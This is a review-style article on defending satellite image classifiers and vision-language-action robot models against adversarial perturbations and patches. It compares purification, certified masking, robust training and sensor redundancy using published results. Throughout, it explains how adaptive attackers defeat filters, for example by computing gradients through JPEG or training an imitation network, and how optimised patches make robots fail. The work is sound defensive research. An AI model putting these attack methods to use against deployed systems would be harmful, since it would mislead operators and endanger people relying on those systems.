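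If each attack had a 10% chance of leading to a public report, five attacks would produce no reports 59% of the time, while 50 attacks would produce none only 0.5% of the time. The lack of reports would then be good evidence against widespread use but weak evidence against a handful of attacks. If the chance were only 1%, even 50 attacks would produce no reports 61% of the time.

Attacks on vision-language-action models are also so recent that attackers have had little time to adopt them.

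### Would an attacker bother to optimise?

These attacks will probably be rare, mainly because there are cheaper ways to deceive an enemy. Old tyres cost almost nothing and require no knowledge of the enemy's software. A convincing decoy may fool an analyst as well as a model, whereas a brightly patterned sheet on an aircraft is likely to attract the analyst's attention. Practitioners remain sceptical of research on adversarial attacks despite thousands of papers, according to the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

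Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger by examining a model on its own. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that models in use are usually parts of larger systems. In the case of the phishing detector, altered logos got past the component that looked for imitations of well-known brands, but other components still flagged the websites, according to MITRE.

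People who consider the threat more serious can reply that simple tricks work partly because models have not been trained on them. Moore wanted military users to be able to label new images and retrain a model themselves, arguing that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. Faster retraining would make each simple trick useful for less time, which would give attackers more reason to search systematically for the remaining weaknesses.

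Decoys already face similar pressure to become more realistic. The War Zone reported that General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that nobody would mistake an inflatable F-35 for the real aircraft, and that a decoy now has to imitate the activity and sensor signatures around a real one. Allvin was not discussing adversarial patterns, but more realistic decoys cost more, so the price of an optimised pattern seems less unreasonable by comparison.

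The skill required may also matter less than it seems, because only the designer needs it. MITRE notes that attackers can obtain existing attack software, and anyone with a large printer can reproduce a finished patch. If a company installs the same robot and model at hundreds of sites, one design might work at many of them.

The value of optimising an adversarial pattern depends on how much more effective it is than an ordinary object in the same place. In simulation, optimisation raised a decal's success rate against overhead detectors by less than two percentage points, whereas an OpenVLA robot completed most of its tasks with an ordinary object in view and almost always failed with an optimised pattern there instead. Attackers therefore have much more to gain from optimisation against a robot of this kind than against an overhead camera, provided they can get the pattern into the robot's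 view and have its model or a closely related one.

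## Can an image be cleaned or masked before the model sees it?

Cleaning an image before classification can restore much of a model's accuracy, but usually much less if the attacker has planned for it. Masking offers a firmer guarantee against patches, but only up to a limited size, and it requires dozens of extra predictions per image.

Operators like these defences because they leave the model unchanged. A mapping agency that has spent months checking a classifier can put a filter in front of it without retraining it. A filter is also an option for a company that bought its robot's model from someone else and may be unable to retrain it.

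### Smoothing and compression

The simplest filter replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. This largely cancels a perturbation that brightens one pixel and darkens the next, while hardly changing a field many pixels wide. If the perturbation varied randomly from pixel to pixel, averaging over three-by-three-pixel squares would cut its typical size to a third. The filter does little against perturbations that vary smoothly, such as artificial fog.

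JPEG compression is more selective. It splits the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding sets many of the faint, fine patterns to zero, which removes part of the perturbation.

Guo and colleagues argued in 2017 that JPEG compression was a very effective defence. In the same year, Shin and Song bypassed it entirely by replacing JPEG's rounding step with a smooth approximation and computing gradients through it, as Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Keep It Real*.

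### Adding noise, then removing it

Purification means processing an image to remove a perturbation before the model receives it. The leading methods use diffusion models. First, the software mixes random noise n into the attacked image x′:

xₜ = √ᾱ·x′ + √(1 − ᾱ)·n

ᾱ starts near 1 and falls with each step t, so later images contain more noise. If ᾱ is 0.97, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.03, or about 0.17. Diffusion models usually store brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.17 equals about 22 of the 255 grey levels. That is much stronger than a perturbation limited to 8 levels, but a person could still make out a harbour.

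The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise and the software subtracts part of it. The network learned from unaltered images, so it tends to restore details typical of those images rather than the attacker's pattern. The classifier then labels the result.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place. Too much erases the scene, and the network may rebuild it as something else.

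### UAD-RS on overhead images

In *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023) present UAD-RS, a purifier for overhead images. They trained one diffusion model each for the UC Merced, AID, Vaihingen and Zurich datasets, and tested UAD-RS against seven attacks. Five used the victim model's gradients, and the other two used ready-made Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack images from the UAE-RS collection.

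The table shows accuracy on AID. Without purification, the iterative gradient attack left every classifier with an accuracy of almost zero.

| Classifier | No attack | Iterative attack, purified | Mixup-Attack, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% | 57% | 30% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94% | 59% | 32% |
| ResNet-18 | 96% | 56% | 35% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 94% | 68% | 53% |

Purification recovered more than half of the lost accuracy under the iterative attack, but a map with a third or more of its labels wrong would still be of little use. Purification worked less well against Mixup-Attack, perhaps because that attack changes the pixels more.

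PSGAN, an older purifier, protected ResNet-18 better than UAD-RS did against five of the seven attacks, by 4 to 14 percentage points, but did worse against Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack. UAD-RS's advantage is that it uses one diffusion model for every classifier and attack on a dataset.

On the Zurich images, where the models label every pixel, the strongest attack cut U-Net's accuracy from 75% to 34%, and purification brought it back to 64%. Purification slightly lowered accuracy in two other cases, from 55% to 53% for PSPNet under Mixup-Attack and from 64% to 62% for FCN-8s under Mixcut-Attack. A third purifier, TGDN, can't be compared on this dataset because its published results for Zurich repeat those for Vaihingen.

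The method would have two problems in practice. To choose the amount of noise, the software purifies 100 attacked images at each of 12 noise levels and picks the level at which the classifier's features most resemble those of unaltered images. An operator would rarely have a batch of images known to carry the same attack. The diffusion model also needs training images like the ones it will clean. When Yu and colleagues cleaned AID images with a model trained on UC Merced, accuracy was 3 to 21 points lower than with a model trained on AID.

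The results do not include accuracy on unattacked images after purification, although such images would make up nearly all of an operator's work. More importantly, every attack targeted only the classifier, so the results cover only an attacker who does not know that the defence exists.

### DefenseNet and adversarial clouds

In *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a network called DefenseNet to clean images for a detector that marks the most prominent objects in an overhead image, such as ships or aircraft. The attack adjusts a layer of artificial cloud until the detector fails. DefenseNet learns from pairs of attacked and clear images to turn the attacked image into the clear one, and the detector stays unchanged.

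The team measured success with the F-measure, which combines the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of object pixels that the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Input | No cleaning | JPEG | DefenseNet | DefenseNet with a dehazing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cloud plus projected gradient descent | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
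| Cloud plus VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

DefenseNet almost undid the attack it was trained on, but it was less effective against attacks it had not seen. The basic version also made the detector worse on ordinary cloudy images, which are far more common than attacked ones. Building DefenseNet around an existing dehazing network avoided this problem.

Sun and colleagues call the first result a white-box defence because DefenseNet was trained on that attack, not because the attacker knew about DefenseNet. As with UAD-RS, the attacker computed gradients through the detector alone. A real attacker might learn about a cleaning step from a published paper or a product manual, and could then include it in the search.

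### When the attacker knows about the filter

Räber and colleagues tested compression as a defense against such an attacker, using everyday photographs from ImageNet. They compressed and decompressed each image before classifying it. One attack computed gradients through the compressor. Another ran the image through the real compressor but took gradients from a second network trained to imitate it.

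The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet50 classifier. The attacks run for ten steps and change each pixel by at most 4/255. The last column shows the most damaging adaptive attack for each compressor.

| Compressor | No attack | Attacker ignores the compressor | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 79% | 49% | 1% |
| JPEG | 70% | 66% | 5% |
| HiFiC (realistic version of Hyperprior) | 62% | 60% | 12% |
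| ELIC | 60% | 59% | 16% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46% | 45% | 16% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62% | 60% | 35% |

JPEG looks like an excellent defence when the attacker ignores it, but it is almost worthless against an attacker who adapts to it. Testing a defence with one adaptive attack is not enough, as the Hyperprior results show. Gradients computed through Hyperprior were so uninformative that the attack left accuracy at 79%, an effect researchers call gradient masking. Gradients from the imitation network cut accuracy to 1%.

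Räber and colleagues conclude that some compressors are hard to attack because their output is realistic. A realistic compressor discards fine detail and generates plausible replacements, such as new leaf texture on a tree. The generated detail can cover the perturbation, and the result still looks like the photographs the classifier was trained on.

The two CRDR settings support this, although part of the gap between them arises because the high-realism setting also preserved accuracy better on ordinary images. ELIC is a fairer comparison with high-realism CRDR because the two started at nearly the same accuracy, and ELIC fell much further. HiFiC is also built for realism but did worse than ELIC, so realism alone is not enough.

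Attackers can also overcome much of the protection that realism provides by running more attack steps. In a test on 5,000 images, raising the number of steps from 10 to 400 cut the accuracy of realistic CRDR from 36% to 19%. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to 6%.

Nie and colleagues proposed an influential diffusion purifier in 2022, and Lee and Kim defeated it a year later. They then proposed an improved version but tested it only against the attack that had defeated the original. In a small test by Räber and colleagues, an attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced the improved version's accuracy to about 20%.

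*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result. Its purifier adds much more noise than earlier ones. To keep the scene recognisable, it steers the early denoising steps towards a random point at a limited distance from the input. The point must be close enough to preserve the content but not so close that the purifier rebuilds the perturbation. On ImageNet, the system kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with perturbations limited to 4/255, about 2 percentage points better than the previous record. The attacker knew the whole system and averaged gradients over 20 random draws.

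If the same holds for overhead images, the accuracies reported for UAD-RS and DefenseNet would fall considerably under an adaptive attack.

### Why a patch needs different treatment

Noise can hide a small perturbation because the attacker changes each pixel only slightly. A patch is harder to hide because the attacker can change a pixel inside it from black to white, and noise strong enough to cover that change would also erase the rest of the scene. With less noise, the purifier may sharpen the patch as if it were a real object.

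In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on traffic signs, adapting the attack to each defence. Their small perturbations changed each pixel by up to 24/255, and their patches covered about 5% of the image.

| Defence | No attack | Small perturbation | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3% | 14% |
| Diffusion purification | 89% | 61% | 46% |
| Making the image more typical, by gradient steps | 93% | 79% | 14% |
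| NAPPure, told the type of attack | 94% | 83% | 74% |
| NAPPure, not told | 94% | 66% | 57% |

The method in the third row was the best of the older ones against small perturbations but gave no protection against patches. NAPPure instead searches for an unaltered image and a patch, including the patch's position and size, that together would produce the picture the camera recorded. The test was easy in one respect, because the patch was always the same size and in the centre of the image.

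Another approach is to locate the patch and blank it out, as the PatchZero defence does. This can work well on patches that resemble those used to train the locator. An attacker who knows how the locator works can look for a patch that both misleads the classifier and escapes detection.

### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removes a patch without locating it first. It covers one square of the image with a blank mask, runs the classifier on the result, then moves the mask and repeats until the masks have covered every possible position of the patch.

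At least one mask must cover the whole patch. Otherwise every masked copy would still contain some of the attacker's pixels, and the attacker might make all the copies produce the same wrong label. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed every s pixels, the mask width m must be at least

m = p + s − 1

In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. Six mask positions along each side, or 36 masks in total, require masks 64 pixels wide, each starting 33 pixels after the previous one. A patch that starts anywhere from pixel 0 to 32 fits entirely under the first mask, and one that starts from pixel 33 to 65 fits under the second, so no starting position is missed.

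If all 36 labels agree, the software returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each minority label, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask. It accepts the minority label only if all the two-mask copies produce that label. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

The proof needs one condition, which is that the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Now suppose an attacker adds a patch:

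- At least one first mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the first round cannot agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
- If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hid the patch leaves a clean image, every second mask gives the correct label, and the software accepts it.

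The final answer is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is. An adaptive attack, which can break a purifier, cannot change this result even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

### What the certificate promises

On ImageNet, the system labelled 83.9% of unaltered test images correctly, and 62.1% of the test images met the condition for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The 62.1% figure, called certified robust accuracy, is a lower limit on the system's accuracy on those test images under any such attack. It does not guarantee that the system labels a particular image in the field correctly, because checking the condition requires the correct label. It also does not cover a patch larger than the operator assumed, or a faint perturbation across the whole image. *MRCert*, a 2026 paper, tries to extend certification to patched images that arrive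 after deployment.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% in the same setting, using one round of masks that covers every patch position six times. If the labels for the masked copies disagree, a label that appears exactly six times wins. This rule appears to leave a gap, because an attacker could let one copy that still shows the patch keep the correct label, so that it appears seven times, and make a wrong label appear exactly six times. It may not be possible to build such a patch, but a certificate has to rule it out. Although the method uses only one round of masks, it needs 1,176 predictions for each image by the paper's formula, while PatchCleanser needs 36 when the labels agree and at most 666 when they don't.

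Masking may require retraining the model. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 2% to 5% of traffic sign images, and that retraining the classifier on masked images raised this to between 54% and 60%. A mask can hide the one digit that distinguishes two speed limits, and it could also hide the helipad that gives an overhead scene its label.

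No one appears to have published a test of certified masking on overhead images or on a robot. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to images with several labels, which would suit a scene containing both a harbour and a car park. Masking is harder to apply to robots that run vision-language-action models. For the 50-pixel patches used against these models, six mask positions per side would require masks 79 pixels wide. Two of them could hide a quarter of the image, including the object the robot is supposed to pick up. These models also output movements rather than labels, so a defender would have to decide how similar two movements must be to count as agreement.

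### Lost detail, altered colours and delay

A filter that removes faint patterns also removes small objects. A house 10 metres wide fills about one pixel in Sentinel-2's sharpest bands, and averaging over three by three pixels cuts its contrast to a ninth. Diffusion models and compressors designed to produce realistic images replace lost detail with invented detail. One trained mostly on intact forest could fill in a small clearing with trees, hiding illegal logging.

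Cleaning can also change the measured reflectance. Analysts often judge vegetation by an index that divides the difference between near-infrared and red reflectance by their sum. If near-infrared reflectance is 0.40 and red is 0.05, the index is 0.78, but if a purifier moves each value by 0.02 towards the other, it falls to 0.69, which an analyst might read as stressed crops. Operators can avoid this by giving the cleaned copy only to the classifier and keeping the original for measurement. UAD-RS worked with three bands at a time, so its results do not show how well purification would preserve all 13 Sentinel-2 bands.

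The delay depends heavily on the method. The table combines timings from Räber and colleagues, who used a consumer graphics card, and Nguyen and colleagues, who used an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The last column assumes that software cuts a Sentinel-2 tile into about 1,850 squares, each 256 pixels wide, and processes them on one chip.

| Method | Chip | Time per image | Time per tile |
|---|---|---|---|
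| CRDR compression | Consumer card | 0.015 s | 28 seconds |
| One round of 36 masks, with ResNet50 | Consumer card | 0.18 s | 6 minutes |
| NADD | H100 | 1.08 s | 33 minutes |
| Nie and colleagues' purifier | H100 | 4.1 s | 2 hours |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight runs | H100 | 47 s | 24 hours |

A robot that takes ten pictures a second has a tenth of a second to process each one, so only compression would be fast enough among these methods. During the 1.08 seconds that NADD needs, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 27 centimetres without new guidance. A robot that takes one picture, plans a grip and then carries it out could wait that long.

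Half an hour per tile is acceptable for satellite images processed on the ground when the next pass is five days away, although the computing time would add up over a whole continent. On board, the limit is electrical power. An H100 draws several hundred watts, far more than a satellite as small as PhiSat-1 can generate. PhiSat-1's cloud detector would have to rely on much lighter filters, such as smoothing or JPEG compression, which are also the easiest to defeat.

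## How much protection does robust training give?

Robust training often preserves around half, and sometimes much more, of a model's normal performance under the kind of attack used in training. It can give almost no protection against a different kind of attack. Unlike most filters, it adds no delay once the model is in use, but the operator needs access to the model's weights and enough data to retrain it.

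### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unaltered images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attack on every image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the perturbation and J is again the loss of a model with weights θ. For each batch of images, the computer first solves the inner problem. It holds the weights fixed and runs projected gradient descent to find a damaging δ for each image. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. New weights have new weak points, so the next batch needs freshly computed perturbations.

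Robust training takes more computation than ordinary training because it runs an attack before each weight update. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025), which concerns images with many narrow spectral bands, uses five attack steps of 2/255, with the perturbation limited to 8/255. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so each weight update takes about six such passes instead of one. A single-step attack would reduce this to two, but the model would train on weaker adversarial examples.

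Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images because some classes differ so little that an attacker can erase the difference. Suppose a healthy field and a diseased one differ by 10 grey levels in every pixel. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 levels can darken the brighter field by 5 and brighten the darker one by 5, making them identical. No classifier can label both correctly under that attack, so adversarial training pushes the model to stop relying on the difference, even though it helps classify unaltered images.

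Some of the clearest measurements come from everyday photographs. The table combines results for standard adversarial training from *Robust Alignment* (2026) with results for public robust ImageNet classifiers from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). AutoAttack is the set of four attacks also used to test the NADD purifier. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for ImageNet, and the usual budget for the smaller datasets is 8/255.

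| Images | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 57% | 25% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46% | 17% |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 79% | 53% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-S | 75% | 54% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, roughly 12 percentage points more than the robust version. Weaker attacks make the robust network look better protected. Its accuracy was 52% under ten steps of projected gradient descent, 5 points higher than under AutoAttack.

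Eleven of the robust ImageNet classifiers scored between 39% and 54% under AutoAttack. NADD scored 44% at the same budget but took about a second per image, so robust training appears to do at least as well without the delay.

### Overhead scenes and objects

Yonghao Xu led the first test of adversarial training on overhead scene classification, published around 2020, and found that it made the networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Robust Generalization of DNNs for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the resistance a network learns on its training images carries over to new ones. This is probably harder to achieve with small datasets such as UC Merced, which has only 100 images per class.

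Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification*, tried to avoid losing accuracy on unaltered images. They treat unaltered and attacked images as two domains, like photographs from two sensors. In their system, MIDANet, one network extracts features and a second predicts which domain the features came from. Training the first network to make the second predict wrongly makes the features of the two domains similar. Features that were the same for every image would also make the second network fail, so a further training term rewards features that retain information about the image. The method doesn't need labels for the attacked images.

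On UC Merced, MIDANet came close to ordinary training on unaltered images and did better than both alternatives on attacked ones.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 73% |
| Adversarial | 76% | 75% |
| MIDANet | 81% | 80% |

The attack was too weak for these figures to show much about security. The ordinary network still labelled 73% of the attacked images correctly, whereas an iterative attack on UC Merced in the Mixup-Attack study fooled ResNet18 every time. Li and colleagues used single-step perturbations and ran projected gradient descent for only one iteration, which removes its main advantage. MIDANet was trained on perturbations of 0.03, or about 8/255. The software also classified each image at six sizes, and resizing can weaken a perturbation. Huang and Hu describe robust scene classification as an open challenge.

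Object detectors are harder to train this way because they produce a class, a box and a confidence score for each object, and a perturbation that disrupts one output may leave the others intact. Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, generate training examples that attack all three. They also adjust the loss to balance robustness across classes. On DIOR, a collection of overhead images, they report substantial gains against projected gradient descent attacks and high accuracy on unaltered images. *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* uses adversarial examples earlier, when the network learns from unlabelled images before it learns to detect objects.

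### Retraining a robot's vision encoder

Xu and colleagues proposed a defence alongside their EDPA patch attack. It retrains only the vision encoder of a vision-language-action model and leaves the large language model unchanged. The training looks for the encoder E that would

minimise: 0.5·‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + 0.5·‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, v is a clean camera image and v′ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to what they were, so the rest of the model still works. The second pulls the features of patched images towards the clean ones.

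The software improves the patch by one gradient step before each update of the encoder. This saves computation because the patch grows stronger over many updates instead of starting afresh for every image. The software resets the patch to random noise every 1,000 updates so that the encoder does not just learn to ignore one pattern.

The table gives OpenVLA's average success over the four LIBERO suites. The encoder had not trained on UADA or UPA patches.

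| Patch | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% |
| Random noise | 53% | 73% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34% |
| UPA | 3% | 39% |
| UADA | 3% | 22% |

Retraining removed nearly all the harm from random patches but lowered the success rate without a patch by about 1.5 percentage points. Against optimised patches, the robot still failed most of its tasks overall, though results varied widely between suites. Under EDPA, success recovered to 61% on the suite that varies the spatial arrangement of objects but only to 9% on the long tasks.

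The gains against UADA and UPA suggest that the protection extends to unseen patches, but a newer patch shows that this protection is limited. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed AGSD, which draws the model's attention to the patch as the model chooses its movements. They also designed a defence, SARF, which matches features and trains the encoder to keep the model's attention on a patched image where the original model's attention would be on the clean one.

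Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two defences on OpenVLA in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, a later study from the same laboratory. Each cell gives success on the Goal suite, which varies what the robot must accomplish, and then on the Long suite.

| Defence | No patch | EDPA patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79%, 54% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| EDPA's defence | 77%, 51% | 60%, 28% | 3%, 1% |
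| SARF | 79%, 53% | 75%, 46% | 73%, 43% |

EDPA's defence gave almost no protection against AGSD. SARF resisted both patches, but the same team designed SARF in response to AGSD, so a patch from another team would be a better test. The EDPA results also differ between laboratories. Xu and colleagues measured 26% on Goal and 9% on Long for their own defence, less than half of what the later study found. Differences in the patches or the training could explain the gap.

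### New patches against the retrained model

An attacker who can obtain the retrained encoder can design new patches for it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA-OFT. They repeated the full 50,000-step patch search against each retrained model and placed one patch in the image from each of its two cameras.

| Suite | Model | No patch | Patches for original model | Patches for tested model |
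|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 97% | 22% | 22% |
| Goal | EDPA's defence | 96% | 96% | 85% |
| Long | Original | 93% | 10% | 10% |
| Long | EDPA's defence | 93% | 85% | 44% |

On the long tasks, new patches removed more than half of the protection, but task success was still over four times as high as without the defence. The benefit therefore did not depend entirely on the attacker using outdated patches. A stronger attack might lower success further, because the team optimised the two patches separately rather than jointly.

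Repeating adversarial training for every new task would take a lot of computation, so researchers in the same study tried to reuse it. For each of two other suites, they subtracted the original encoder's weights from the retrained ones. They then averaged the two differences and added the result to the encoder for Goal or Long. The differences were nearly perpendicular, so averaging shortened them. Scaling the average up by a factor of 1.35, to the typical length of a single difference, raised success under the old patches from 77% to 95% on Goal and from 62% to 79% on Long. Against new patches, success was 81% on Goal and 47% on Long, similar to the results of retraining for each suite.

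The reused weights kept the same weakness as the original defence. On OpenVLA, differences learned from EDPA patches gave success rates of 2% and 1% under AGSD, while differences learned with SARF gave 72% and 43%.

The team also tested printed EDPA patches on a real PiPER robot arm controlled by π0, with 100 trials per task and condition. Average success over four tasks was 68% without a patch and 20% with one. Retraining for each task raised success with a patch to 49%, and reusing weights from other tasks raised it to 46%. There were enough trials to show a real benefit. However, the team tested the defences only under attack, so it is unclear whether the retrained robots worked as well as before without a patch. The patches also appear to have been designed for the unprotected model. In the earlier PiPER tests of SARF, average success under AGSD rose from 23% to 65%.

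### Training on random light

Running the inner attack during training is sometimes impractical. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) replaced it with random changes to the training images when defending robots against a coloured spotlight. In simulation, they searched for the light's most harmful colour, intensity, height and beam angle. On one LIBERO suite, a small vision-language-action model called SmolVLA completed 81% of its runs in ordinary light, 15% under random spotlights and none under the optimised spotlight.

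Training on images with random changes in hue, saturation and brightness raised success under the optimised light to 79%. But the model had largely stopped using colour. On a real arm that had to pick either a red or a blue ball, it succeeded at most 49% of the time in ordinary light, compared with 79% for the model without this training. A robot that always picked up a ball but ignored its colour would succeed about half the time.

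Watanabe and colleagues then kept hue fixed and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. SmolVLA succeeded in 95% of trials in ordinary light and 89% under attack. Random examples can work here because the spotlight has six parameters, so broad sampling covers many of the attacker's options. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour channels has 7,500, and random sampling would almost never produce a pattern like an optimised one.

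### Practising against an opponent

Grasp planners have a longer history of training against opponents, though mostly physical ones. In *Supervision via Competition* (2016), an opposing robot behaviour tried to shake objects out of the gripper, so the grasp planner had to learn firmer grips. Three rounds of this training raised success on unfamiliar objects from 43% to 58%, and adding an opponent that snatched at the object raised it to 65%. Training on about 6,000 examples with the opponent gave a 52% success rate, compared with 47% from 16,000 extra ordinary grasps.

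A person can also act as the adversary. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) reports 52% success after 200 training episodes with a human adversary, compared with 28% after the same number with a simulated one. When the testers applied random disturbances, these rates fell to 34% and 22%. Only one person, a member of the research team, trained the robot in this test.

These methods teach a robot to choose secure grips, but they do not show whether altered camera images would still mislead it. No one appears to have trained a planner on optimised shapes, such as those from Wang and colleagues' AdvGrasp, and then attacked it again. Such training could help the planner find a different grip on an altered object, but a network whose input covers only the surface near the fingers still could not detect a shifted centre of mass.

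### Ordinary defects and deliberate attacks

Satellite operators already test models on poor images, and a model that passes might seem safer against attackers too. *RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven foundation models (geospatial or general vision) and two conventional networks on image defects based on satellite specifications. It measured each drop in score as a percentage of the model's own score on clean images. The averages below are for the most severe level of defect.

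| Defect | Most severe level | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of resolution | Pixels four times as wide | 33% |
| Sensor noise | 5% of each band's average signal | 10% |
| Wrong brightness scale | 15% too bright or too dark | 5% |
| Misaligned bands | Two pixels | 2% |

Combined defects can do much more harm than one would expect from these averages. In the worst case, a combination lowered performance by 38 percentage points more than its most damaging component did alone. Combining wrong brightness, lower resolution and noise caused an extra loss of at least 5 points in 25 of 40 model-dataset pairings. The extra loss was largest when poor resolution had already reduced performance but not ruined it.

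Models that were robust to one image defect often failed on another. On a version of EuroSAT, lower resolution cut DINOv3-Sat's score by 81%, while wrong brightness cut it by 0.5%. RAMEN's score fell by 16% and 17.5% respectively. If robustness to one ordinary defect does not carry over to another, there is little reason to expect it to protect against an optimised perturbation.

Training on the expected defects helped. Faruk and colleagues retrained the small final layer of each foundation model on images from one dataset, degraded with the same types of defect as in the test. The average performance loss from severe noise fell from 16% to 4%. The loss from severely reduced resolution fell from 52% to 20%, remaining higher because detail missing from the image is hard to recover. For robots, *STRONG-VLA* (2026) reports gains of up to 12.6% for OpenVLA under disturbances like those in training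 and up to 7.8% under new ones.

In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-sensing chatbot to answer consistently when they added random cloud and fog to the image or reworded the question. The chatbot answers four versions of each task: the original, one with an altered image, one with an altered question, and one with both altered. The training compares its good and bad answers and makes the good ones more likely.

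| Model | Scene labels: clean, altered | Questions: clean, altered |
|---|---|---|
| RemoteShield | 75%, 71% | 89%, 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68%, 63% | 71%, 58% |
| GeoChat | 65%, 39% | 81%, 49% |

The benefit is clearest in question answering, where RemoteShield lost 3 percentage points and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, lost 13. On scene labels, RemoteShield lost 4.4 points and Qwen3-VL lost 4.9, so RemoteShield's lead there came mostly from better accuracy on clean inputs. No attacker tuned the fog to fool the model, but such tuning seems to have caused most of the errors in the fog attack by Zhuang and colleagues.

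A test with random defects estimates the average loss over a distribution D, while an attack looks for the highest loss within a permitted set S:

average case: average over δ drawn from D of J(θ, x + δ, y)

worst case: maximum over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose one in a million permitted perturbations fools a model. A test of 10,000 random perturbations would find no failures 99% of the time, yet a gradient attack might find one in a few steps. Yu and colleagues found the same gap between random and optimised perturbations in change detection.

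A model that passes a worst-case test may still fail on ordinary defects, because they may be outside the range of changes the test covers. For example, a 15% brightness error changes a pixel value of 200 by 30 grey levels, nearly four times the limit for a model trained to resist changes of up to 8.

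## Does adding sensors, dates or viewpoints help?

Extra measurements help most when an attacker has to cause errors in each one in a different way and the system compares the results. They help much less when one object can cause errors in all of them, or when a single network combines them and depends mainly on one measurement.

The argument for redundancy is that an adversarial pattern has to work across several sensors, dates or viewpoints at once. Paint that misleads a camera hardly changes a radar echo, and a pattern designed for bare soil in March may fail among crops in June. If an attack fools each of two models half the time, and the failures are independent, it fools both only a quarter of the time. However, much of the evidence suggests that the failures are often not independent.

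### One combined model or two separate ones

An operator with two sensors can feed data from both into one network, which is called sensor fusion, or run a separate model on each and compare the results. An attacker only has to change one output to fool a fused model, and altering the input from one sensor may be enough. With separate models, the attacker has to make both give the same wrong answer, because a disagreement would raise an alarm.

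Published attacks on satellite models that fuse optical and radar images are hard to find, so the closest detailed evidence comes from autonomous driving. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five models that combine a camera with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate the distance to everything in view. The table compares the effects of heavy vertical blur in the camera image and the loss of 70% of the radar points.

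| Model | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision | −25% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection precision | −25% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +175% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +412% | +3% |
| DORN | Distance error | +333% | +2% |

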